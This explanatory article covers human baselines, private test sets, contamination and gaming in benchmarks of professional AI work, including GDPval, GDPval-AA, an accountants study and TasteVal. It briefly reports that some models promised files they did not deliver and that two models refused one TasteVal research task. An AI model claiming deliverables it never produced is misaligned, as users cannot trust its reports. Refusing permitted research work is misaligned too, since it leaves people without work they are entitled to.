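# Human expert baselines and private test sets in benchmarks of professional AI work

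## Why scores on professional tasks need a human comparison and a hidden test

An AI benchmark is a set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Researchers use benchmarks to measure what AI models can do and to compare them. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks in *Measuring what Matters* and found that fewer than one in ten used complete real-world tasks. A newer group of benchmarks takes its tasks from the work of paid professionals, such as a bank analyst's valuation model, a lawyer's opinion on a data breach or a freelance designer's product animation. These benchmarks are meant to show how much of that work AI can already do.

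Scores on professional tasks are hard to interpret on their own. In November 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 came first among ten models on the AI Productivity Index (APEX), a test for four professions from the company Mercor, with a score of 67.0%. Each answer is graded against a rubric, a list of pass-or-fail criteria, and 67.0% is the average share of criteria that GPT-5's answers met. In one sample case about a company buyout, for instance, an answer meets a criterion if it puts the investors' net yearly return at 29.79%, give or take 0.3 points.

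In *The AI Productivity Index*, Bencheck, Vidgen and colleagues (2025) took the result as a sign that models still have substantial limitations in typical professional work, but they reported no score for human professionals. GPT-5 was well behind bankers, lawyers and doctors if they would have met 90% of the criteria, but ahead of them if they would have met 50%. The lower figure is plausible. On a different set of tasks, all in accounting, GPT-5 scored about 69%, while the twelve licensed accountants tested by Barton (2026) in *Human Baselines for Benchmarks* averaged about 37%.

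A reader also needs to know whether the tasks were in the model's training data. If anyone can download the tasks, the reader can't tell how much of the score came from memorization. Mercor therefore keeps the 400 scored cases of APEX unpublished.

### Three forms of human comparison

The most direct way to compare models with professionals is to give both the same tasks and mark their work by the same rule. The professionals' measured result is the expert baseline, and its usefulness depends on who takes part and under what conditions. A partner at a law firm and a recent graduate will produce different baselines, and so will the same person given a day or an hour. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI models, therefore asks developers to report the number of participants, their qualifications, how the study recruited them, the conditions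 of the human test and any important differences from the AI's test. Under the checklist in *BetterBench* (2024), a benchmark earns full marks on this point only if its makers explain how they measured human performance. Only 32.4% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed included any comparison to a human baseline.

Other benchmarks start from work that a professional has already finished, called the reference deliverable, and graders compare the AI's attempt with it. Two examples are OpenAI's GDPval, which covers 44 occupations, and the Remote Labor Index, a collection of freelance projects from the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI. The usual score is the win-or-tie rate, which is the share of comparisons in which graders judge the AI's work to be better than or as good as the human's.

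Human-level performance on a benchmark scored by win-or-tie rate is well below 100%. If a second, equally skilled professional did all the tasks and graders called 20% of the comparisons a tie, the second professional would win about half of the rest, or 40%, for a win-or-tie rate of 60%. In general, equal skill gives a rate of (1 + t)/2, where t is the tie rate. A model that scores 60% in this example therefore matches only the professionals who made the reference deliverables. The score also depends heavily on what graders look for. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, compared GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and APEX-Agents (a later Mercor test), and noted that little is public about what leads graders to judge work as a paying customer would, instead of by surface appearance.

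Researchers also use human working time as a comparison, recording or estimating how long a professional needs for each task and treating that time as a measure of difficulty. The nonprofit evaluator METR defines a model's time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. If a model completes half of the tasks that take people two hours, and few of those that take eight, its 50% time horizon is about two hours.

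The hours humans spend on tasks can be used to roughly compare very different benchmarks. Brand and Burnham give averages of 2 hours per task for APEX-Agents, 7 for GDPval and 29 for the Remote Labor Index. But hours measure labor, which is only loosely related to difficulty or value. Many of the 29 hours seem to go into fiddly multimedia detail, and two hours of an experienced corporate lawyer's time could cost more than the $600 that clients paid for an average project in the index. The 29-hour figure is also based on times the freelancers reported themselves. Completion times also don't measure the quality of the human's work.

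All three forms depend on who marks the work and what tools the model has. Many benchmarks use an automated judge, an AI model that grades work in place of a human expert. APEX uses Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to check each answer against each criterion. This is cheap to repeat and probably reliable enough when a criterion states a single figure, but it is a weaker substitute for an expert when the judge must assess the quality of a design or an argument.

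The tools come from the scaffold, the software around a model that gives it files, programs and repeated attempts. A poor scaffold can make a model look worse than it is. In the first runs of the Remote Labor Index, according to Brand and Burnham, models had one hour in total per task and little relevant software. Photoshop did not run on the Linux desktop that some of them used. The freelancers had worked under no such limits, so part of the early gap may have come from the set-up. (The organizers later extended the time and added software, and Claude Opus 4.5 still reached only 4%.)

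### How a public test wears out

A benchmark's public set is the part that anyone can download. Once it is online, its tasks and answers can end up in models' training data. Contamination means that a model was trained on test tasks or their answers, or can look them up. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) compares it to giving students the problems and solutions before an exam. The students may not memorize every answer, but they will do better than students who never saw them.

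Researchers can sometimes detect that a model has memorized a test. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) gave four openly available base models (models that have not yet had their final training as assistants) a few solved examples and a test question, then let each model keep writing after its answer. Some wrote out more questions from the same test with the official answers, none of which were in the prompt. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, including a typing error in the original, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9%. These tests are old and widely copied, so the rates are weak evidence about newer professional benchmarks, but they show how severe contamination can be.

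A simple example shows what it does to a score. Take a public test of 100 tasks and a model that can solve 50% of such tasks by its own ability. Suppose it has also memorized the answers to 20 of the 100. It gets those 20 right and solves half of the other 80, so its score is

0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6, or 60%.

Suppose a model has memorized the answers to 20 of a test's 100 tasks and can solve half of the rest. It scores 60% on the test but would score 50% on fresh tasks of equal difficulty. In general, a model with ability p that has memorized a share m of the test scores m + (1 − m)p, which overstates its ability by m(1 − p). The same 20 memorized answers therefore help a weak model most. They raise a model from 10% to 28%, but a model at 90% only to 92%. The gap between those two models shrinks from 80 points to 64, so contamination also makes models look more alike than they are.

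One remedy is to give memorized tasks no credit. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* did this on 20 benchmarks, and ERNIE's average fell from 85.2 to 68.6, moving it from first to last among the four models. This adjustment can make a score too low. In the example, the adjusted score would be 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%, ten points below the model's true ability, because the model could have solved half of the memorized tasks anyway. The adjusted score can also be too high, because the paper counted only exact matches as memorized, so looser forms of memory still earned credit.

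Developers can also make a test less informative without training on any of its tasks. They can write practice tasks that resemble it, or tune a model to its answer format and to whatever its graders reward. This can happen without bad intent. Bean and colleagues point out that when many people work to improve on one benchmark, the methods that survive are the ones that suit it. The usual check is to change the tasks slightly. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that on 89 coding tasks with altered requirements or starting code, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's score fell from 75.8% to 62.5%, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro's fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. These drops look like the result of tuning, although the altered tasks may also be somewhat harder for anyone, and no human took both versions.

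*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) provides some evidence against a large, general distortion of scores from benchmark gaming as of late 2025. It estimated each model's ability twice, once from benchmarks that developers were thought to optimize for and once from the others. If developers had been gaming the first group, models should have looked stronger there, but the difference was not statistically significant. However, an average over many models and tests can easily miss a strong effect in a few of them.

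A score can mislead even if the model never trained on the test questions, because developers choose which version to publish. Suppose a company tests 20 equally good versions of a model, and their scores vary independently by chance with a standard deviation of 2 points. The highest of the 20 scores will be, on average, about 3.7 points above the versions' true level. That advantage disappears on a new test. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports a gain of about 50 points from testing 20 private versions in a simulation of Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard where users vote between two models' answers. The simulated family of models averaged 1,200 points.

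Yang and Chen (2026) report in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* that Meta tested 27 versions of its Llama 4 model on such a platform before one release. They also show that the effect of testing many versions is usually smaller than the number of versions suggests, because versions of one model tend to fail on the same questions. Under the assumptions they tried, 27 related versions require the same correction as 5 to 19 independent ones.

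The main defense is a private, or held-out, test set, which the makers keep unpublished and use only for scoring. Most professional benchmarks publish a sample to show what the tasks are like. OpenAI released 220 of GDPval's 1,320 tasks, and the Remote Labor Index released 10 of its 240. No model can have memorized the rest while it stays secret. Secrecy does less against the other two problems. Developers can still learn the style of the tasks from the published sample. They can still choose the best of many versions of a model from the scores alone, so the makers also have to limit how often a company may take the test. A drawback of secrecy is that outsiders cannot check the hidden tasks for mistakes.

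### Two causes of saturation

A benchmark is saturated when scores are so close to the maximum that it no longer separates models. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) checked 60 benchmarks for saturation by testing whether the gap between the top five models was larger than chance would produce. They found high or very high saturation in 29. Small tests saturate early. On a test of 100 tasks, a score of 95% has a standard error of about 2 points, so a lead of one or two points is little evidence that one model is better.

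If the leading models all score about 96% on a public test, a leaderboard can't show whether they learned to do the work, which would be progress, or memorized the test, which would not. If they memorized it, their scores would fall on fresh tasks, and a private test set would have prevented the problem. If they learned to do the work, they would score just as well on fresh tasks. Keeping the test private would not have kept it useful, because the models didn't need to see it to score well.

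Akhtar and colleagues found that private benchmarks were about as saturated as public ones, and they warn against relying on secrecy to keep a test useful for long. Their sample had 56 public benchmarks but only 4 private ones, too few to settle the question. Their index also measures only how close together the top scores are, so it can't show whether models had already seen the questions. A private test may saturate just as fast as a public one and still be worth the trouble, because its scores will reflect ability rather than earlier exposure to the questions.

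Human-level performance is different from saturation and can be well below 100%. Professionals overlook things, and strict rubrics deduct points for each mistake. Benchmark makers often choose tasks because models fail them, which can make a test harder than ordinary work. Some tasks are also broken. When OpenAI audited coding problems that its models kept failing, it found many whose automatic tests reject correct solutions, so even a flawless programmer would lose points. The accountants averaged 37%, so a model could outscore them with most of the scale still above it, and the test could keep separating better models from worse ones long after that.

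## GDPval: AI work compared with an expert's own deliverable

OpenAI introduced GDPval in September 2025 to test AI models on work from 44 occupations, including lawyer, software developer, real estate broker and sound technician. For each task, an experienced professional wrote the request and produced a reference deliverable. Other professionals from the same occupation then compared this deliverable with a model's attempt and chose the better one. The human baseline for each task is therefore a single piece of work by the person who devised the task.

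### How OpenAI chose the work

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, started from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Within each sector, they picked the occupations with the highest total wages among those done mostly on a computer. They had GPT-4o label each task in O*NET, the US Labor Department's database of occupations, as digital or not. An occupation counted as computer work if at least 60% of its tasks were digital, with more weight on the frequent and important ones. Workers in the 44 chosen occupations together earn about $3 trillion a year.

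GDPval has 1,320 tasks, 30 for each of 44 occupations, and OpenAI published 220 of them, five per occupation. An average score therefore counts a small occupation as heavily as a large one. Despite the benchmark's name, the score isn't an estimate of the share of GDP that AI could produce.

The experts who wrote the tasks needed at least four years of experience in their occupation and had 14 on average. OpenAI interviewed and quizzed applicants and accepted fewer than one in ten. At least three people reviewed each task, including one from the same occupation who confirmed that a colleague could complete it with the information given.

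The usual figure for the length of a task is seven hours, based on the task writers' own reports, which reviewers checked. For the public tasks, the paper gives an average of 404 minutes (about 6.7 hours) in one place and 9.5 hours in another, with a median of 5 hours and a maximum of 100. The length of a typical task can therefore be given only roughly, as about a day.

### One task from request to verdict

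Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, the leaderboard of an independent testing company, shows one of the public tasks in full. The worker is the audio technician of a touring band and must send each venue a stage plot, a one-page plan of where the musicians and their equipment go. The two lead singers hear themselves through earpieces but also want loudspeakers in front of them. The drummer also sings, uses no earpiece, and wants a speaker at the ten o'clock position. The bass player also plays accordion and acoustic guitar, which each need their own connection box. The plan must be a landscape PDF with the front of the stage at the bottom, icons for the equipment, and numbered lists of inputs and outputs at the top.

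The professional who wrote this request also made a stage plot. A model works alone from the same request, using tools such as web search and code execution, and produces its own PDF. A grader who does this work for a living then compares the two unlabeled PDFs against the request and picks one or calls a tie. The grader checks factual details, such as whether the bass player is on the correct side of the stage. "Stage right" means the performers' right as they face the audience, which is the left of this page, so a model that reads it as the right of the page will get this wrong. The grader also judges qualities such as whether a stagehand could read the plan at a glance.

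Each comparison took graders over an hour on average. For the launch results, OpenAI ran each model three times on each of the 220 public tasks and had three graders judge every attempt, which gives 1,980 comparisons per model. OpenAI removed model names from the file names, but the blinding was imperfect because its own models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok sometimes called itself Grok.

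### What the win-or-tie rate shows

Claude Opus 4.1 came first of the seven models at launch, with a win-or-tie rate of 47.6%. Patwardhan and colleagues wrote that the best models were approaching industry experts in quality. However, a model that matched the experts would have a win-or-tie rate of (1 + t)/2, where t is the tie rate. This is above 50% whenever there are ties, which would put 47.6% further below human level than it looks.

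Claude Opus 4.1 won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons with professionals' work and lost 52.4%. A model that matched the professionals would win as often as it lost, so its combined rate of wins and ties would be above 50% if there were any ties. If 10% of comparisons were ties, Claude won 37.6%, and matching the professionals would have required a combined rate of 55%. If 20% were ties, it won 27.6%, and the required rate was 60%. On those assumptions, Claude was about 7 to 12 points short of the professionals, rather than the 2.4 points by which it missed 50%.

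By February 2026 the best official scores were well above human level. Brand and Burnham give the wins and ties for two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and the other columns follow from them:

| Model | Wins | Ties | Losses | Win-or-tie rate | Rate at equal skill | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 60% | 14% | 26% | 74% | 57% | 17 points |
| GPT-5.2 (xhigh) | 50% | 21% | 29% | 71% | 60.5% | 10.5 points |

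GPT-5.2 Pro won about 70% of the comparisons that had a winner. Its win-or-tie rate is only 3 points higher than the other version's, but its lead over human level is 6.5 points larger, because more of the other version's score comes from ties. If each tie counted as half a win, equal skill would always give 50%, regardless of the number of ties.

Some charts count only wins, including the default chart from Epoch AI, the research group that published Brand and Burnham's review. On that measure, human level is below 50%. With 21% ties, for example, it is 39.5%, half of the remaining 79%. A reader who sees GPT-5.2 (xhigh) at 50% could therefore think it only matches the experts when it is clearly ahead of them.

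Nine judgments of the same task are not independent, so the standard error of a launch score is between 1 and 3 points, depending on how strongly those judgments are correlated. A difference of a few points could therefore be chance, but a 17-point lead is too large for that.

The formula's placement of human level is less certain. OpenAI reported no results for a second professional doing the same tasks, so the formula depends on the assumptions that two professionals would tie as often as the model and the professional did, and that neither would have an advantage. The professional who wrote the task probably does have an advantage, because they know what they meant by the request, so an equally skilled colleague might lose to them more often than not. In that case human level is lower than the formula puts it, and models passed it earlier. If the task writers put little effort into their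 own deliverables, the effect would be the opposite, since a careful colleague would easily beat them. Patwardhan and colleagues describe the experts as well compensated but give no amount.

### Why models lost

At launch, the most common reason Claude, Gemini and Grok lost to the expert's deliverable was that they had not followed all the instructions. Gemini and Grok frequently promised a file but didn't deliver it, or ignored the data supplied with the task. GPT-5 followed instructions best and lost mainly on formatting. More than half of its PDFs contained stray black squares.

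OpenAI then used a longer prompt to tell GPT-5 to convert its files to images and inspect them before submitting them. The black squares disappeared, the rate of serious formatting errors in PowerPoint files fell from 86% to 64%, and GPT-5's win rate rose by 5 percentage points. The prompt added no knowledge of accounting, law or nursing, so part of the gap between GPT-5 and the professionals came from checking and presentation.

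Many of the losing deliverables were still usable. OpenAI asked new experts to rate GPT-5's work that had lost to the human's. About 29% of their ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including 3% that were catastrophic (harmful or dangerously wrong, such as a false diagnosis). In another 23%, the new expert, unlike the first, preferred GPT-5's version. In the remaining ratings, nearly half of the total, the work was acceptable but the human's was better.

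### How far graders agree

The 23% is in line with how often professionals disagree about these deliverables. Patwardhan and colleagues scored each verdict as 1 for the model, 0 for the human and 0.5 for a tie, and defined the agreement between two graders as 1 minus the difference between their scores. Agreement averaged 71%. Graders who tossed coins would agree 50% of the time, so the professionals agreed modestly more than chance. Averaging over hundreds of comparisons cancels random disagreement but not a preference that most graders share, such as a liking for polished layout.

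OpenAI also built an automated judge from GPT-5 that agreed with the human graders 66% of the time. The paper presents this as only 5% below the 71% agreement between human graders. But chance agreement is 50%, so the judge is 16 points above chance and the humans are 21 points above, which puts the judge's above-chance agreement about a quarter lower. The judge agreed with experts less often on the work of strong OpenAI models, which fits other evidence that models favor their own output. OpenAI marked 12 of the 220 public tasks as ungradable by this judge and still recommends using human experts. Automated judges later failed more clearly on newer models' work in the Remote Labor Index.

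### What the cost and speed figures leave out

OpenAI said at launch that models could do these tasks roughly 100 times faster and 100 times cheaper than experts. *GDPval-AA v2*, an encyclopedia-style article on systems-analysis.ru, points out that these figures covered only the model's running time and price. The GDPval paper reports that GPT-5 was 90 times faster and 474 times cheaper on the same basis.

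The paper also works out what happens when a professional checks the result. Suppose the professional has the model try once, reviews its work, and does the whole task by hand if the work isn't good enough. The expected time is

M + R + (1 − w)H,

where M is the model's running time, R the review time, H the time the task takes by hand, and w the chance that the model's work is good enough. For GPT-5, M is about 4.5 minutes, R is 109, H is 404 and w is 0.39. The total is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes. The professional saves 44 minutes on a task of nearly seven hours, a speed-up of 1.12 times, and the cost falls from $361 to about $307. With GPT-4o, which was good enough only 12.5% of the time, checking and redoing the work took longer than never using the model.

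These estimates are too pessimistic about AI in some ways. They treat any deliverable that falls short of the expert's as worthless, although nearly half of GPT-5's losing work was acceptable, and they assume that the professional then starts from scratch. They also leave out the time spent reviewing a human's work, and they price the experts' hours at the median wage for the occupation, which is probably less than people with 14 years' experience charge. If GPT-5.2 Pro's 74% replaces GPT-5's 39% and everything else stays the same, the formula gives about 219 minutes, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

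The main omission in the AI's favor is the cost of catastrophic errors. If GPT-5 lost 61% of its comparisons and 3% of those losses were catastrophic, then about 1.8% of all its deliverables were catastrophic. Someone who used all of its work unchecked would save about $360 per task, but an average loss of $20,000 per catastrophe would cancel those savings. A wrong diagnosis or a bad contract could easily cost more than that.

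### Where the design is weakest

GDPval tasks are self-contained. Experts rated 89% of the public tasks as well specified, and the benchmark excludes work that depends on talking to other people, proprietary software or long familiarity with an organization. The model also gets only the files it needs, whereas an office worker has to find them among many others. For these reasons, Brand and Burnham expect that even a near-perfect score would mean people delegating more tasks to AI, much as programmers already do, rather than AI automating whole jobs.

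OpenAI tested part of this itself by cutting the prompts to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where in the files to find the data and how to lay out the result. GPT-5's win rate fell, and the model struggled to work out the missing context. The full prompts therefore supply some context that a professional would normally have to work out. The paper reports no professionals working from the short prompts, so the test doesn't show how much better a person would cope. Models also did best on tasks of under two hours and steadily worse on longer ones, so an average over all tasks overstates how well they would do on large projects.

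The graders did not have to use the work, so they had little reason to judge it as a client would. If a stage plot left out a loudspeaker, the venue would find out when the band arrived, but a grader could miss the mistake and never learn of it. Layout and formatting contributed a good deal to Claude Opus 4.1's first place, while GPT-5 was more accurate. Clients do pay for good presentation, and the graders worked carefully, spending over an hour on a comparison and justifying their choice in writing. Still, a panel that had to use the work might have ranked GPT-5 above Claude Opus 4.1.

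Hindsight is a smaller problem. More than half of the tasks rely on web research, and Brand and Burnham found that about 5% of the 220 tasks, or about 11, are written from a point of view that is now in the past. One task is to analyze the energy market in the first half of 2025, and a model tested in 2026 can look up what happened. But even if hindsight turned all of these tasks from losses into wins, the score would rise by only about 5 points, much less than GPT-5.2 Pro's lead.

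The launch scores also come from the 220 public tasks, not the 1,100 that OpenAI kept back. Outside developers could not have trained on the public tasks before the release, but they could have trained any later model on them. Graders choose between two deliverables, such as two stage plots, so a model has no answer key to memorize. Developers can still tune their models to graders' tastes, and OpenAI's formatting prompt shows that this adds a few points to a model's score.

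OpenAI designed the test, hired the graders and ran the models, including its own. A competitor's model came first at launch, which is some evidence against favoritism. But the models did not all work under the same conditions. OpenAI tested Claude through its ordinary web app, gave its own models web search and a code tool with extra software installed, and published no details of the set-up for Gemini or Grok. OpenAI also decides which models to test and when. In February 2026 an OpenAI model had the top official score, while outside tests suggested that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 might have beaten it.

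### GDPval-AA, an outside version with AI judges

Those outside tests came from GDPval-AA, which Artificial Analysis runs on the 220 public tasks. OpenAI's method needs about 2,000 hours of professional grading for each model, so Artificial Analysis uses AI judges instead. It gives every model the same tools and up to 250 steps per task. One of three judge models, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, then compares two models' anonymized submissions and picks the better submission.

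The results become Elo ratings, a system that chess players use. Only the difference between two ratings has a meaning. If one model is d points ahead of another, its expected share of wins, with ties counted as half, is

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

A model with a 100-point Elo lead over another is expected to win 64% of their comparisons, and one with a 400-point lead 91%. Elo ratings can show how models compare with people only if human work is rated on the same scale, which it wasn't in the first version of GDPval-AA.

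The scale included human work for a few months. In June 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) launched a second version that set human performance at 1000. Claude Fable 5 scored 1818, Claude Opus 4.8 1638 and GPT-5.5 1531. Taken literally, these scores mean that the human expert would win about one comparison in 22 against GPT-5.5 and fewer than one in 100 against Claude Fable 5.

These figures show a much larger lead over the experts than human judges found a few months earlier. With ties counted as half, professionals gave GPT-5.2 Pro 67% against the experts, which corresponds to a lead of about 120 points, compared with 531 for GPT-5.5. Some of the difference is probably progress, since GPT-5.5 is a newer model. But AI judges may also rate AI-made documents higher than professionals do, and Artificial Analysis published no human judgments of the same work that could be used to check this.

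In September 2026 Artificial Analysis changed the scale again. It now fixes one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, at 1600 and rates all the others relative to it. Patwardhan and colleagues had suggested something similar to keep GDPval useful once models surpassed the human baseline. Graders could then compare new models with strong older ones. This keeps the test usable, but the ratings no longer measure how a model compares with a professional.

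Artificial Analysis's current leaderboard, which includes models released up to November 2026, ranks Claude Opus 5.5 first with 1866 points, followed by Meta's Muse Wonder Full with 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1856. The margins of error are about 26 points either way, so the order of these three could be due to chance. The top six entries are within 36 points of each other, and the first would beat the sixth only about 55% of the time. The test now does little to separate the best models, even though Elo ratings have no maximum.

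Artificial Analysis has gradually reduced the benchmark's weight in its Intelligence Index, which combines several tests into one score. GDPval-AA made up 20% of the index in June. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) doubled the share of private test sets to 40% to make the index harder to game, and cut the weight of GDPval-AA, which has no private set, to 10%. In October the company dropped GDPval-AA from the index, though it still runs the test on new models.

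## Accountants and AI researchers given the same tasks as the models

GDPval compares a model's work with one expert's finished work. Two studies from October 2026 had professionals do the same tasks as the models and scored everyone by the same rule. Claude Opus 5 easily outscored twelve accountants in one study, and Claude Opus 5.5 beat a group of AI researchers by a smaller margin in the other. The second result is more impressive because that study did much more to get the best out of its human participants.

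### Twelve accountants and four month-end closes

At the end of each month, a company's accountants check its records, correct them and work out the final figures. Barton, a researcher at Mercor, had 12 certified public accountants (CPAs) do four tasks of this kind, simplified from tasks in Mercor's APEX-Accounting benchmark. In each one, the accountant searched a company's files for the right numbers, did the calculations and delivered a table of results. The accountants averaged about five and a half years of experience and worked without AI.

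Most of the accountants' attempts took between half an hour and three hours. Their scores ranged from 0% to about 90% and averaged about 37%. Claude Opus 5 made 20 attempts, scored 100% on all of them and finished each in under ten minutes. Models passed the accountants' average only recently. GPT-4o scored close to zero, OpenAI's o3 passed the average in spring 2025, and several current models score at or near 100%. Some cheaper models, such as Qwen3.5-122B, still score below the accountants' average.

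The four tasks are a small sample of accounting, and they were easier than the full benchmark, which has 160 private tasks. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best model at the benchmark's launch in July 2026, Claude Fable 5, met 56.4% of the criteria on average. The benchmark's web page, Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Accounting*, gives a top score of 71.5%, but for a set of 100 tasks. The twelve accountants would probably have scored below 37% on the full benchmark, so the best models may be ahead of them there too, but the study didn't test this.

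Barton also compared the cost per criterion met, which was $0.21 for Claude and $10.35 for the accountants, with their time valued at the median US accountant's wage. Part of this 49-fold difference comes from the accountants' low scores, because the $10.35 includes the time they spent on criteria they missed. If they had met every criterion in the same time, instead of about 37% of them, the cost would have been about $3.83 per criterion, or 18 times Claude's.

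### Why the accountants averaged only 37%

The task writers originally wanted to stump AI models. They added realistic requirements that were hard to spot and made later figures depend on earlier ones, so overlooking a single number could make most of a table wrong.

Suppose a figure in the final table is right only if the accountant has handled ten separate details correctly, such as which month an invoice belongs to. An accountant who gets each detail right 90% of the time will get the figure right about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰), while one who gets each detail right 99% of the time will get it right about 90% of the time. A modest difference in care can therefore cause a large difference in score, and the accountants could have scored 37% while handling most of the details correctly.

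The accountants also had no colleagues to ask and no previous months at the company to draw on. Claude lacked both too, but accountants normally rely on them. One of the task writers told Mercor that the traps were realistic and that the results were due to the conditions and the scoring.

The participants' average of 37% falls between the scores the task authors had expected from a junior accountant (about 30%) and a mid-level one (about 55%). Barton calls the participants junior, but licensed accountants with five and a half years of experience could also count as somewhere between the two levels, so the score is some evidence that they made a normal effort. More senior accountants would probably have done better, although even the forecast for mid-level ones is far below 100%. The professionals who wrote the full benchmark had a median of 11 years in the field, and Mercor (2026) reports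 that most of them had worked at a Big Four accounting firm.

Mercor had originally planned to measure how much AI assistance improves accountants' work, which would normally mean comparing accountants who have AI with accountants who don't. That comparison became much less informative once Claude scored 100% alone, because an accountant could give Claude the files, copy out its answer and also score 100%. The 63-point gain would not measure how well people and AI work together, since the accountant would have contributed nothing. The study might have worked with GPT-5, which scored 69% and so left mistakes for an accountant to catch. A study of AI assistance needs tasks that the AI can't yet do perfectly, and these tasks met that condition for little more than a year.

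### How TasteVal tests a researcher's judgment

The second study covers AI research. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured what they call experimental research taste, the ability to choose useful experiments and draw the right conclusions from them. They keep the benchmark's eight tasks private but published one example that they had left out of the test.

In the example, the researcher has a pool of about 5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of raw web text in nine languages and must choose 500 million of them to train a small language model. The score depends on how well the model predicts unseen text, and all nine languages count equally. The pool contains 1.21 billion tokens of German but only 12 million of Zulu. An equal share would be about 56 million tokens per language, so the Zulu text would have to appear between four and five times. The researcher has to find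 out whether that much repetition helps, how much spam to remove, and whether some languages need more than an equal share.

The researcher, whether human or AI, describes an experiment in words, and a separate AI agent, Claude Opus 4.8, writes all the code, runs the experiment and reports the results. The agent is not told whether it is working for a person or a model. Another AI model checks each description and rejects it if it leaves research decisions to the coding agent. After each report, the researcher plans the next experiment, until the run has used 40 hours of computation on one H100, a powerful AI chip, or 120 hours have passed.

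Because everyone has the same coder, a slow programmer with good ideas isn't at a disadvantage. There was little sign that separating models from the code held them back. Opus 4.8 did about as well when it both planned the experiments and wrote the code itself.

The 24 human experts had recently worked at organizations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind, NVIDIA and the University of Oxford, and had research experience related to their task. Before starting, each spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading about the field and writing a short review of it. They then worked under the same limits as the models, for a median of 67 hours, and could not use AI to design experiments or interpret the results. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline.

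### What TasteVal found

The main result is a compute multiplier, which compares how much computation a model and the best expert need to reach the same score. If the expert needs all 40 hours to reach a final score and the model passes it after 20, the model's multiplier is 2. If the model's final score is one the expert reached after 10 hours, its multiplier is 10/40, or 0.25. A second measure compares only the final results, on a scale where a deliberately weak solution scores 0 and the best expert's result scores 1.

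Jaffe and Sherburn tested 20 models, with six runs per task. The table gives results for eleven of the models at high reasoning settings, with 95% confidence intervals in parentheses.

| Researcher | Compute multiplier | Final result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15–4.37) | 1.14 (1.01–1.31) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75–3.70) | 1.09 (0.91–1.29) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77–3.02) | 1.13 (0.94–1.32) |
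| Claude Opus 5 | 1.29 (0.69–2.33) | 1.11 (0.91–1.35) |
| Best human expert | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 (0.45–1.78) | 1.01 (0.80–1.37) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.59 (0.31–1.09) | 0.92 (0.71–1.15) |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.47 (0.24–1.11) | 0.84 (0.55–1.13) |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 (0.16–0.54) | 0.70 (0.39–0.98) |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 (0.06–0.21) | 0.53 (0.22–0.73) |
| o1 | 0.07 (0.03–0.14) | 0.22 (0.06–0.48) |
| GPT-4 | 0.03 (0.01–0.08) | 0.22 (0.06–0.55) |

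Four models are ahead of the best expert on both measures, but only Opus 5.5's lead is clearly more than chance. (A version of Opus 5 that had to keep thinking while its experiments ran also had a clear lead, with a multiplier of 2.11.) The intervals are wide because there are only eight tasks and the models' multipliers vary enormously between them. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 refused one of the eight tasks, which the table leaves out of their results. On the seven tasks that every model did, their multipliers were almost the same as in the table.

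Opus 5.5 needed less than half of the expert's computation, but its final results were only about 14% better. This makes sense if progress slows late in a run, as it usually does in this kind of work. The expert may spend the last 20 hours on a small improvement, so a model that reaches the same result sooner saves a lot of computation without ending up far ahead.

The compute multiplier of the leading models, which describes how quickly they reach a given result, has doubled about every 3 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. Final results have doubled only every 14.6 months over the whole period since 2023, with no clear acceleration.

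An average Opus 5.5 run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert at $119 an hour. Both figures include the coding agent and the chip. The model's lead might have been larger if its runs had been allowed to cost as much as the experts.

The human runs also help interpret how the models worked. An AI labeler sorted 540 of the models' final submissions by originality and found none with a truly new component. None of the experts' submissions had one either. Of the experts' submissions, 72% combined known methods, 20% only tuned an existing recipe, and 8% changed the structure of a known method. The tasks may not require invention, or 40 hours on one chip may be too little for it.

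One clear advantage of the experts was that the strongest of them began by measuring how much results varied by chance, and later ignored improvements smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether an improvement was due to chance.

Jaffe and Sherburn also point out that their tasks provide a quick and reliable score, which real research often lacks. When they withheld the scoring method on four tasks, Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance. The experts' results still came from runs in which they could see their scores. They would probably have done worse without them too, so 0.54 likely understates how well Opus 5 compares with people under the same conditions.

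TasteVal also gives the researcher a problem to solve, so it doesn't test the choice of what to study. Models seem to be weaker at that. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that the newest models designed better studies than a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to come up with better questions.

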